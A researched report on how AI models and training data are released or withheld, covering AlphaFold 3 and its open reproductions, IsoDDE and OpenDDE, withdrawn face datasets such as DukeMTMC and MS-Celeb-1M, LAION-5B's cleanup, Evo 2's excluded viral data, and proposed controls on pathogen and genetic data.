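After the letter gathered more than 500 signatures, DeepMind and Isomorphic announced that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They also raised the website's limit to 20 predictions a day. They published the code on 11 November 2024, and Goddard (2024) told fellow researchers the same day in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. *Nature*'s *Addendum* to the paper records the change and describes the release as "inference code", meaning code for running the model but not for training it.

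Access to the weights still required DeepMind's approval. Applicants had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for a decision, which was at DeepMind's "sole discretion". The terms forbid commercial use, fine-tuning (training the model further for a special purpose) and distillation (training another model on its outputs). Academics therefore got most of what they needed to check the paper, but drug companies, which could pay the most, got nothing they could use in their business.

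The release soon helped outside researchers test the model. In early 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues published Runs N' Poses, a test of how well such models handle proteins and drug-like molecules unlike those in their training data. Benchmarks since the launch have shown that AlphaFold 3 can perform poorly on unfamiliar structures, as Isomorphic Labs (2026) now acknowledges. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from a website that accepted only listed molecules. The weakness matters commercially because a new drug is often a molecule unlike any in the training data.

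### The reproductions

By the time DeepMind released the weights, others had begun to publish substitutes. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after the paper. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, also released a model, Protenix, within months, and presented it in a preprint dated January 2025 as a comprehensive reproduction of AlphaFold 3. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 in November 2024 under an open licence that allows commercial use.

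OpenFold3 took longer to develop, but its release included more. AlQuraishi's group had begun work from the pseudocode by June 2024, and OpenFold, the consortium he leads, released a preview version on 28 October 2025, nearly 18 months after the paper. Anyone, including companies, may use it. OpenFold publishes its training data and source code along with its models, so other teams can retrain the models from scratch as well as run them.

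The reproductions came close to the original, though how close depends on the task and on who is judging. MIT's announcement, *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* (Ouyang), claims "AlphaFold3-level accuracy". Stephanie Wankowicz, who co-wrote the protest letter, said of the earlier copies that other teams had "gotten close, but not super precise", as quoted in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

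Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) published some of the most recent comparisons in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, a preprint from Aureka AI Research about a later open model called OpenDDE. They tested how well several models predict the way an antibody attaches to its target, which is one of the hardest tasks in the field and valuable for designing medicines. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 with a measure called DockQ and counted anything above 0.23 as correct. One set of 164 structures was too new for the earlier models to have trained on.

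| Model | Developer | Correct on the new antibody structures |
|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | 16.7% |
| OpenFold3 | OpenFold consortium | 21.9% |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | 25.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | 50.0% |

Another antibody test, FoldBench, includes AlphaFold 3 itself, which got 48.8% right, while Protenix-v1 got 48.5%. ByteDance had caught up with the original, at least on this task. The low scores for the other three models show that several groups can follow the same pseudocode and end up with models of very different quality. They don't show that the three are poor models in general, since antibodies are only one category and these figures come from a team with a competing product.

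### What made reproduction possible, and what took months

The reproductions depended on public data as much as on the pseudocode. If Isomorphic had trained AlphaFold 3 on structures from drug companies' private collections, the pseudocode would have been much less useful. DeepMind's earlier release of AlphaFold 2's weights also helped. AlphaFold 3 was trained partly on tens of millions of structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted, and OpenFold could use the public weights to generate a similar collection.

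Generating the training data was slow and expensive. OpenFold needed about 100 times as much data as for its reproduction of AlphaFold 2. Part of the work was computing sequence alignments, which line up related proteins so that equivalent amino acids fall in the same column. The alignments alone had taken four million hours of donated computing time for the earlier project. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of Boltz-1's lead developers, said that biologists built the public Protein Data Bank for their own purposes, so preparing it for training meant finding many odd cases by trial and error.

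Training was also harder than it had been for AlphaFold 2, which OpenFold had largely matched on its first attempt. For AlphaFold 3, OpenFold had to balance many kinds of molecule, and improving the model on one could make it worse on another. The published material also left out some of the necessary know-how. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, told Science News that certain technical settings appear in neither the code nor the supplement. His team worked without them, and some differences from the original remain.

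The costs varied widely with how much a team rebuilt. Boltz-1's developers, a small group of doctoral students and researchers, needed four months and borrowed processors from the US Department of Energy and the company Genesis Therapeutics. OpenFold's business development manager estimated in December 2025 that the project had used about $17 million of donated computing. AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset alone cost around $15 million. If both estimates are about right, preparing the data cost several times as much as all the other computing.

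The first thorough reproduction took the most resources because later teams could build on it. Hua and colleagues trained OpenDDE partly on data that OpenFold had released and drew on the designs of both OpenFold3 and Protenix. By publishing its data, OpenFold weakened DeepMind's control more than it would have by releasing only the weights.

### Why drug companies paid for an open model

Much of OpenFold's support came from pharmaceutical companies, which guard their own secrets but did not want to depend on Google. They could not use AlphaFold 3 commercially, and a licence from a company such as Isomorphic would have cost more than a share in OpenFold. Understanding AI divides the $17 million among 37 participants, or roughly $460,000 each.

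Companies can download the same model without paying, so economists would expect them to free-ride. OpenFold reduces the temptation by giving only its members early access to new models and a vote on research priorities. AlQuraishi's group gets computing power and advice about which predictions matter in practice.

The companies are less willing to share data. Only about 2% of the structures in the public databases include a molecule with drug-like properties, while drug companies hold thousands of such structures. In October 2025, five of them announced a joint project to train OpenFold3 on their private collections. Each company trains a version on its own 4,000 to 8,000 examples, then a Berlin firm called Apheris combines the versions into one model and sends it back for another round. This trains the model on about 20,000 examples without any company giving its structures to another.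 The resulting model builds on the public one, but only the contributors may use it. Outsiders cannot build an equal model without the private data.

### Publishing less, and later

DeepMind has also become more reluctant to publish in general. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the directors of Stanford University's HAI institute, reports that DeepMind no longer publishes technical details of its leading models. To protect its competitive advantage, the article says, the company has also introduced six-month embargoes on papers and stricter internal review. The article describes a similar shift at OpenAI and other companies, from journal papers to blog posts and product launches. The directors are arguing for more investment in universities, and they don't include DeepMind's side when they report the embargoes.

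DeepMind described what AlphaFold 3 could do and how it worked without an embargo, and the first competitor took four months to publish a substitute. Under an embargo, competitors do not start until the paper appears, unless they learn of the result some other way. A six-month embargo followed by a four-month reproduction would give a laboratory about ten months' lead, and longer if the paper leaves out the method.

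Isomorphic Labs' next announcement, on 10 February 2026, presented IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine) in a blog post and a 27-page technical report. The report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), gives results but hardly any indication of how to achieve them. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and redistribute it, but nobody outside the company and its partners can run the system.

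### What Isomorphic claims for IsoDDE

Isomorphic reports large gains on problems that matter to drug designers. IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, which contains the structures least like the training data. On a set of 334 unfamiliar antibody structures, it produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. High-quality predictions have a DockQ score above 0.8, while 0.23 is enough to count as correct.

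IsoDDE also estimates binding affinity (how strongly a molecule attaches to its target), which AlphaFold 3 was not built to do. Chemists usually calculate this with slow physics simulations that start from a measured structure. Isomorphic says that IsoDDE can beat these simulations without a measured structure, and that it outperformed every other machine-learning method on three public benchmarks.

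IsoDDE can also find pockets where a drug might bind, using only the protein's sequence. Isomorphic gives the example of cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For 15 years researchers knew of one main place to attach a drug to it. Laboratory work that appeared in 2026 found another, which is hidden until a molecule binds there, and IsoDDE located both. The example is impressive, but the company chose it, and one success doesn't show how often IsoDDE predicts pockets that don't exist.

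Scientists who spoke to *Nature*'s news team were impressed and frustrated. In the article, which Scientific American ran as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called IsoDDE "a major advance" and said its performance on unfamiliar molecules suggested the company had done something quite new. He added that outsiders know none of the details. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the company had no plans to reveal how they work, but he hoped the report would spur on other teams.

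The report still gives competitors some help. Like Arrow's second inventor, a team competing with Isomorphic now knows that a better result is possible, and because several of the tests are public, it can measure how far it still has to go. But it cannot learn from the report whether to spend its money on more data, more computing or a new design. Jaderberg said only that the improvement came from a combination of all three.

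### OpenDDE's claim to have caught up

In July 2026, five months after the announcement, Hua and colleagues published OpenDDE and claimed that it reached the accuracy reported for IsoDDE on several benchmarks. They released the weights, training code and tests under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Preparing the data took five weeks on 80 processors. Training took about seven more weeks, mostly on 400 processors, and used roughly 414,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, training would cost about $830,000, excluding staff, data preparation and failed experiments.

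OpenDDE reproduces IsoDDE's level of performance, but Isomorphic may have used none of the same methods. OpenDDE's developers started from AlphaFold 3's published design and tripled the width of the part that tracks relationships between pairs of building blocks, so that part needs about nine times as much computation. They also added a stage that treats a protein's backbone and side chains separately before placing the atoms, and during training they rewarded the model for surfaces that fit together.

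On the new antibody structures, OpenDDE got 66.4% right, compared with 50.0% for Protenix-v1, and on FoldBench it got 70.0%, compared with 48.8% for AlphaFold 3. These are large improvements if they hold up. The comparison with IsoDDE is weaker because Hua and colleagues had no access to it and could only compare their scores with Isomorphic's published ones. They refer to "IsoDDE-level" accuracy in their abstract, but later say that a gap remains and that OpenDDE is narrowing it. The safest reading is that OpenDDE comes near IsoDDE on antibodies and may equal it on some tests.

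They write that, without Isomorphic's training recipe or data, they cannot say how much of the remaining difference between the two systems is due to design, data, scale or the way each system generates its predictions. They show that models trained with more computing power tend to do better on antibodies. But they compare only a handful of models, which also differ in design and data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of computing power.

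Part of the problem is how OpenDDE ranks its own predictions. When it made hundreds of predictions for each new antibody structure, at least one was correct for nearly 90% of the structures, but the top-ranked prediction was correct for only about 69%. Better ranking could therefore raise its accuracy without changing how it generates structures.

OpenDDE covers only part of what Isomorphic announced:

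| Ability | Isomorphic's report on IsoDDE | OpenDDE's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Antibodies and their targets | 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 | Claim to match the reported accuracy on several benchmarks |
| Small molecules in unfamiliar proteins | More than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases | Make no claim that the model is optimised for this |
| Binding affinity | Better than other machine-learning methods, and able to beat physics-based ones | Leave it for future versions |
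| Finding pockets from the sequence alone | Found both known sites on cereblon | Report no results |

Small molecules are the most serious omission, because the small-molecule result had impressed AlQuraishi most. Hua and colleagues found that a model's success with proteins is a poor predictor of its success with small molecules, so progress on antibodies is not evidence that progress on small molecules will follow soon. Boltz-2 is an open alternative for predicting binding affinity, but Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE performs considerably better.

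The published scores for both OpenDDE and IsoDDE come from their developers' own tests. Anyone with suitable processors can check OpenDDE's results, but outsiders have no way to test IsoDDE's. AlphaFold 3's trouble with unfamiliar molecules became widely known through benchmarks designed by outsiders, and any similar weakness in IsoDDE could remain hidden for as long as Isomorphic keeps the system private.

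How far others can catch up with IsoDDE may depend on how much of its lead came from private data. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that Isomorphic had tried to gain access to drug companies' private structures, and that nobody outside knew how much such data had contributed. Isomorphic says that it uses public, synthetic and licensed data. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop both Boltz models, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still finding ways to get more out of public data. OpenDDE's results on antibodies support his view, since its training data came from public collections. The question is still open for small molecules, for which drug companies hold thousands of structures that the public archive lacks.

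## DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M: withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

In 2019 Duke University and Microsoft withdrew two datasets of people's images that researchers had been downloading since 2016. Their task was harder than that of OpenAI and DeepMind, which held files back before outsiders had copies. Duke's dataset, DukeMTMC, came from cameras on the university's campus, and Microsoft's, MS-Celeb-1M, came from photographs on the web. Researchers kept publishing work that used the images, mostly through altered copies and trained models that neither organisation controlled.

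### What the datasets contained

In March 2014, eight cameras at Duke recorded about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes. Researchers from Duke and an Italian university published the video in 2016 as a benchmark, a shared test for comparing programs that track several people as they move from one camera's view to another's.

Duke's ethics board had approved filming in a defined indoor space and sharing the data only on request, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, the computer scientist in charge, apologised in a letter to the same newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He wrote that posters at every entrance to the area had instructions for people who wanted their data erased, and that nobody had asked for this.

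Critics also objected to how others used the video. Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, who investigate how face datasets are used, verified 143 citations by Chinese researchers, almost half the worldwide total. Users included two Chinese military academies and several companies that supplied facial recognition to the police in China. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) lists IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Homeland Security among the Western users. Tomasi said he had never worked on facial recognition and had wanted to study how objects move in video.

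MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. Microsoft had not asked for their consent, and many were not celebrities in the usual sense. In *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey (2021) found 798 journalists among them, along with academics, activists and prominent critics of surveillance. Microsoft also circulated a list of a million names, most of them without images, so that others could look for more photographs. A team with links to the Chinese company SenseTime used the list to collect about 7 million images of another 285,000 people. Deleting Microsoft's photographs could not remove the images that others had collected.

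### The withdrawals

The *Financial Times* reported on both datasets in April 2019. Duke's spokesman said the university took its site down on 25 April, although some accounts, including *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), give 2 June. He added that Duke could not know how people had used the data while it was online.

Microsoft removed its dataset at about the same time, without an announcement. Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, wrote that it had "quietly disappeared". Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". Another statement, in Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*, described the site as an academic one run by an employee who had since left, and neither explanation mentioned privacy.

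### The study of nearly 1,000 papers

Three researchers at Princeton University, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, made the most thorough count of later use in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They listed 54 datasets for recognising faces and people and studied three closely. Two were DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, the most cited of the datasets that had been withdrawn by their creators. The third was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of news photographs that has been available since 2007, long enough to show how a dataset's use changes.

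Peng and colleagues began by looking for derivatives of the datasets, because searching only for papers that cited the originals would have missed many people who used derivatives. They used a program to pull relevant passages out of papers, then read the passages. Next, they used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to list papers that cited an original or one of its better-known derivatives. By December 2020 they had found 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for LFW.

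They drew samples of 275, 276 and 400 papers, spread across years of publication. Because a few papers appeared in more than one sample, there were 946 in total. Peng went through them and recorded whether each paper used the data or merely cited it, and which version it used. These are the uses he found in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals:

| How researchers used the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
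|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Model already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total in the sample | 73 | 54 |

The samples covered about a fifth of the papers, so the full lists probably contain around 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in that year. These figures are probably low, because the search missed some derivatives and most of the study did not cover use outside published research.

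Some of the 2020 papers may have been under way or under review when the datasets were withdrawn. The counts also don't measure how many more papers would have used the data without a withdrawal. They do show that use continued on a large scale, and that almost all use of DukeMTMC was through derivatives. One derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses.

In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives after the takedown, which they dated to June 2019. At least 116 of these relied on derivatives. This count covers a different period and does not come from the later sample, so the 135 cannot be added to the 73, and the lower number does not show a decline.

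### How the images stayed in circulation

Some people shared complete copies. In June 2019 MS-Celeb-1M reappeared on Academic Torrents, a network where people who download research data also share it with others. By 10 June users had downloaded it 44 times, and copies were available from at least nine countries. Peng and colleagues found another copy on the Internet Archive's site. They found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC video, so that withdrawal may have worked for the original files.

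Derivatives made this success matter much less. Peng and colleagues identified 35 derivative datasets: 8 from MS-Celeb-1M, 7 from DukeMTMC and 20 from LFW, which nobody had withdrawn. Some contained the original images, while others added only labels or instructions. Five of the seven DukeMTMC derivatives included original images, and the two most popular of these five were still online.

DukeMTMC-ReID consists of pictures of individual people cropped from the campus video. Its creators used the positions that the Duke team had already marked, so a program could apparently do all the cropping. Researchers use the derivative for a different purpose from the original, re-identification, which means recognising a person whom another camera has already recorded. Critics object to this work because it is useful for surveillance. Some of the same students later appeared in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset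 for recognising faces in low-resolution footage.

Other derivatives added sensitive information. Racial Faces in the Wild sorted images from MS-Celeb-1M into four groups, using scores from commercial software that estimated people's race. A later project used the dataset to study bias in facial recognition. Even derivatives with benign purposes can give people another place to obtain the images.

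Models trained on MS-Celeb-1M also remained available after the dataset was withdrawn. Peng and colleagues found six classes of model that developers commonly trained on it: VGGFace, Probabilistic Face Embeddings, ArcFace, LightCNN, FaceNet and DREAM. They located 21 GitHub repositories that had released such models, and 20 still offered them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use it to recognise faces immediately, or adapt it to another task, without obtaining the dataset.

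Licences did little to stop this. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistributing the data or derivatives. When it deleted the website, it also removed the official copy of those terms, although an archived version survived. Duke's licence also ruled out commercial use but allowed derivatives under the same terms. All four available DukeMTMC derivatives kept the non-commercial condition, compared with four of seven for MS-Celeb-1M. Even if everyone had obeyed the licences, a large gap would have remained, because police forces and armies are not commercial users.

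The condition was even rarer among models. Of the 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three restricted commercial use, nine used licences that permit it, and nine had no licence. Peng and colleagues also read 14 online discussions about whether a company may use a model trained on non-commercial data. One participant said that most people assume dataset licences do not bind the resulting models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did."

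Suppose Microsoft's researchers found a photograph of a journalist on a newspaper's website and included it in MS-Celeb-1M. Another team crops it to her face and puts it in MS1MV2, a cleaned-up version of the dataset. Microsoft then deletes the MS-Celeb-1M site, but MS1MV2 stays online. A programmer trains an ArcFace model on MS1MV2 and posts the weights on GitHub under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. A security firm downloads the weights and builds them into an office entry system. The firm has never handled the journalist's photograph or seen Microsoft's terms, and Microsoft cannot recall the model if she complains.

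The firm's part in this example is the hardest to document because companies seldom disclose what data they used to build their products. Peng and colleagues call their own evidence of commercial use tentative and anecdotal. They and Harvey documented the earlier steps much better, because researchers name their data in papers and programmers post their models publicly.

### Why the withdrawals sent a weak signal

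Peng and colleagues distinguish between two effects of withdrawing a dataset. Withdrawal can cut off access to the data, and it can signal to other researchers that using the data is wrong. The signal can matter even when copies remain available, because journals and conferences can refuse papers that use them.

They think that Duke and Microsoft weakened this signal by not explaining the withdrawals where users would look. Tomasi apologised in a student newspaper, but the DukeMTMC page showed only an error. Microsoft's page contained only filler text, and the company's statement that a research challenge had finished gave nobody a reason to stop using the dataset. Neither organisation asked people to delete their copies. Even Microsoft's researchers seem not to have taken the removal as a ban. According to Harvey, some of them published a paper in November 2019 that used MS-Celeb-1M, and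 released a smaller version of the dataset.

Confusion was probably not the only reason the datasets stayed in use. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts in which people asked where to get the withdrawn datasets, and two of the posts referred to the privacy investigations. One student writing a thesis on re-identification said that every paper on the subject used DukeMTMC. Such a benchmark is hard to abandon because a new method's score means little unless earlier methods were tested on the same data.

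The creators of Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs with some racist and misogynist labels, gave much clearer instructions in 2020. They explained what was wrong and asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. But *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) reports that the dataset still circulated widely. Two popular datasets based on it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, also remained in use. A clear notice may reduce use, but neither study compares datasets with clear and unclear notices closely enough to show by how much.

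### Stewardship, identifiers and deprecation notices

Peng and colleagues want dataset creators to keep watching how people use a dataset after its release, and to change the terms or restrict access when problems appear. They also want creators to say whether the licence covers trained models and which kinds of derivative it allows, and to decide on each request for access to riskier data. Duke's ethics board had originally required access on request. With a record of applicants, the university could at least have notified them.

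Dataset creators cannot keep track of everything that happens to their data on their own, so Peng and colleagues ask conferences to make authors list the datasets they used, justify the choice and check that none has been withdrawn. Some dataset creators told them that the work already brings little credit and that more duties could discourage people from doing it. Peng and colleagues accept that this is a real drawback, and suggest that conferences reward dataset work more.

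Tracking also requires better identifiers. None of the 38 datasets in the study had a DOI, the permanent reference number that most journal articles have. Of 60 papers that Peng and colleagues checked, only six gave a web address for the data. Among the 142 papers that used DukeMTMC-ReID, 29 cited only the original DukeMTMC paper, so a reviewer could not have told from the references which dataset the paper used.

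Luccioni and colleagues propose a formal procedure for deprecating a dataset, which means declaring that people should no longer use it. The creator would publish a report in six parts:

- the reasons for the decision;
- how the creator will end access and limit further use, including through derivatives;
- how users can appeal;
- a timetable;
- who may still study the data, and under what conditions;
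- a check by conferences that new papers do not use it.

The dataset would also have a permanent identifier, and a central repository would record its status. In the proposal's invented example, a laboratory withdraws six million photographs of faces, emails everyone who downloaded them, and asks another site that hosts a copy to replace it with a notice. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests keeping the report on a page linked to the dataset's DOI, so that it stays accessible after the files are removed. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) would let government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups issue such notices when a dataset's creators have abandoned it.

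*Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little to fix the underlying problems. Outsiders also need the data to investigate systems trained on it. Luccioni and colleagues partly meet this objection by allowing controlled access for research.

These measures would mainly strengthen the signal, and they would work best on academics who want to publish. Peng and colleagues say they assume goodwill and do not address malicious users. A regulator can go further when it knows who holds the data. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that required Ever, a photo app company, to delete certain users' photographs and the models it had trained on users' photographs. Nobody could negotiate a similar settlement with everyone who had downloaded MS-Celeb-1M.

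### LAION-5B: a public notice and a cleaned version

The German non-profit LAION handled a later withdrawal more openly. Its dataset LAION-5B, which developers used to train image generators, contained more than 5.85 billion entries, each linking to an image on the web. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*. LAION took the dataset offline and published a notice about the findings (2023) on its website.

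On 30 August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its dataset, after working with Stanford and child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada. LAION had removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. The release gave researchers a replacement for legitimate work, which Duke and Microsoft had not offered. Because LAION distributed links rather than the images themselves, removing an image from its original site also stops anyone from fetching it through an old copy of the list, but does not affect copies that developers have already downloaded.

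Models were again the hardest part to recall. An older version of Stable Diffusion, trained on LAION data, stayed easily accessible for months after the withdrawal, until Runway ML removed it. Stanford's David Thiel, who wrote the December report, praised the cleaned dataset but said distributors should now withdraw the "tainted models" too, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

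### Later evidence

Peng and colleagues' figures end in 2020, and later work has mostly repeated their warning without a new count. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), for example, tells researchers to prepare for the possibility that a dataset has been deprecated. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) did search GitHub projects again and found four using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the earlier 21. The lower figure is not good evidence of a decline, because the 2023 paper searched for the dataset's name, while Peng and colleagues searched for particular models, many of which a name search could miss.

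*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026), a preprint from October 2026, finds a similar problem with scientific papers. peS2o, a collection of research papers for training language models, included about 12,200 that journals had retracted. For 79% of these, the collection did not mention the retraction. The study shows that a public retraction often fails to reach copies that others have already made, but it does not measure whether people still use withdrawn datasets. Gracia also could not show that errors in the datasets he examined had caused any of the mistakes in models' answers.

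## Biological data kept out of public release

Duke and Microsoft tried to withdraw datasets after other people had copied them. Some biologists and government agencies have tried to act before release. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, left certain viruses out of its training data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares most of its collections of human genetic data only with approved researchers. In early 2026, a group of scientists and legal scholars proposed similar controls for new data on dangerous viruses.

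### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns to predict text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes its training on 9 trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, from all domains of life. The model can predict how a genetic change might affect an organism and can write new sequences. The Microbiologist reports that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released the model's weights, code and training resources.

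BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that, to reduce misuse, the developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and people) from the training data. When prompted for human viruses, the model produced only random DNA. It also performed poorly at predicting how well such viruses survive and reproduce.

*Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a model of viral proteins, notes that the first Evo and an open version of the protein model ESM3 also left viruses out of their training data. The viral protein model's developers kept them in, since viruses were its subject, and judged the risk low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. None of these developers needed an outside body's approval for their decisions.

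By leaving the viral sequences out of the training data, Evo 2's developers withheld a ready-made ability to work with them from everyone, including virologists. The sequences themselves remain in public databases. Later work indicates that leaving data out of an open model does not durably prevent it from gaining the missing ability, so the omission mainly affects people who use the model as released. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that, before release, evaluators should consider what a model might do with more data as well as what it can already do.

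Omitting data also has drawbacks. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that it can mean excluding large amounts of data, while the most competitive AI systems start from enormous general collections. Vaccine researchers may also need the same knowledge of viruses that developers want to keep from attackers.

### The proposal for five data levels

Restricting access to the data would avoid relying on each developer to leave them out. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposed this approach. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on data after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists discussed the safety of genetic engineering. A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026),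 sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, which are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels despite the similar name.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Open to anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of users' activity |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with accredited identities |
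| 3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approved uses, with secure computing environments |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known forms | Users who pass advance screening, with secure computing environments |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. The rules would apply only to newly created data, so existing public collections would stay open. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that "legitimate researchers should have access" to the restricted data.

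Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would specify which virus families, kinds of measurement and quantities of data belong at each level. Scientists would classify their data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would handle the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also apply to private companies, which many American research rules cover only if they take government grants.

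The case for leaving old data open depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that genetic sequences alone reveal too little about how a virus behaves in a living body, so laboratory measurements of its effects matter more. Results from Evo 2 and ESM3 show that removing viral data weakens a model, but not which kind of viral data matters most. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, much of the important material is already public, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels.

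### How NIH controls human genetic data

NIH has run a similar system for years, although it was designed to protect the people who gave the data, not to prevent biological attacks. According to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, NIH restricts access to 21 of the 28 repositories of individual genetic data that it maintains or supports. Researchers remove names and other identifiers before submitting data, but advanced methods might still identify some participants. Participants may also have agreed only to certain uses, such as research on one disease.

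A researcher must apply for access separately for each project and reapply every year. An NIH committee checks whether the project fits the participants' consent and whether it could lead to discrimination against a group. NIH received about 47,200 requests in the 2023 fiscal year and approved around 78%.

Universities and other institutions share responsibility for enforcement. Those that submit data must certify any limits on its use, and those that store it must secure their servers. Users must report a security breach within 24 hours of discovering it. Software developers with access must also take security training and file a follow-up report within three business days, as COGR's *Summary on Updates to NIH GDS Policy* (2024) explains. NIH can suspend access or require a plan to correct the problem, and the data policy is part of the terms of relevant grants. A university therefore risks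 its research and funding if it breaks the rules, while an anonymous person who downloads images of faces from a file-sharing network faces no such risk.

Most NIH repositories let approved researchers download data to their own institution's computers. The All of Us programme, which aims to enrol at least a million people, instead makes researchers analyse its data on its cloud platform. The programme audits users at random, and the platform sends an alert when someone moves a large amount of data. Researchers may not publish results that describe fewer than 20 participants. If NIH suspends a user, it can cut off access without having to find a copy on that person's computer.

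This protection is incomplete. Federal auditors started a forbidden download from All of Us by ticking a box saying they understood the policy, according to Digital Health Insights. The platform could not automatically distinguish sensitive records from permitted results, so its operators relied on warnings and on monitoring afterwards. NIH responded that other controls compensated for this. Alder reported for FedScoop that the auditors also found the operators had rated the system moderate risk, because NIH had not told them that genomic data's importance to national security called for a high-risk rating.

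Bloomfield and colleagues want data at levels 3 and 4 kept in secure environments, where researchers would run their code and take out only results that had passed a check. They could not take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. Such environments work for ordinary health research, but training a large AI model inside one would need far more computing power, and nobody has yet shown that they work at that scale.

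### Breaches of the NIH system

NIH gave GAO a list of 40 confirmed violations from July 2018 to May 2024. Ten were only failures to cite a database, and seven were security breaches, such as a compromised server. In seven cases, researchers used data for work outside their approved request, and in three cases, unapproved people gained access. NIH imposed penalties in eight cases and was still investigating nine in September 2024.

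The total is small compared with the number of requests, but it is a minimum because NIH relied on researchers' progress reports, their own admissions and whistleblowers to find violations. It did not routinely check whether users had encrypted the data or locked their server rooms. The New York Times' *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026) reviewed government records covering a longer period and counted at least 63 improper releases, unapproved uses or exposures to theft since 2007.

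The children's data came from two projects, including the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. People used the data to write papers claiming that racial groups differ innately in intelligence. According to El Español's *Escándalo eugenésico en EEUU* (2026), they obtained the data through a researcher with approved access whom NIH was already investigating over another study. In 2024 a person in China obtained ABCD data by pretending to belong to an American university.

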